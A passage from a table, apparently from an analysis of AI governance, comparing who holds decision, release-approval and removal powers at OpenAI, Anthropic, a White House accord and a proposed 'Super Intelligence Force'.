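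| OpenAI | Chief executive and company board | The Foundation's safety committee, for releases | The company board, whose directors the Foundation can replace | Parliamentary removal by a small group |
| Anthropic, under its 2026 filing | Chief executive and board | A majority of the board | The board, most of whose directors the trust elects | Parliamentary removal, which founders and employees may be able to overrule |
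| White House accord | Each company | Nobody outside the company | Nobody, under the accord | Single executive in each company |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president, on its advice | Nobody on the Force | Voters or Congress | Single executive with an advisory council |
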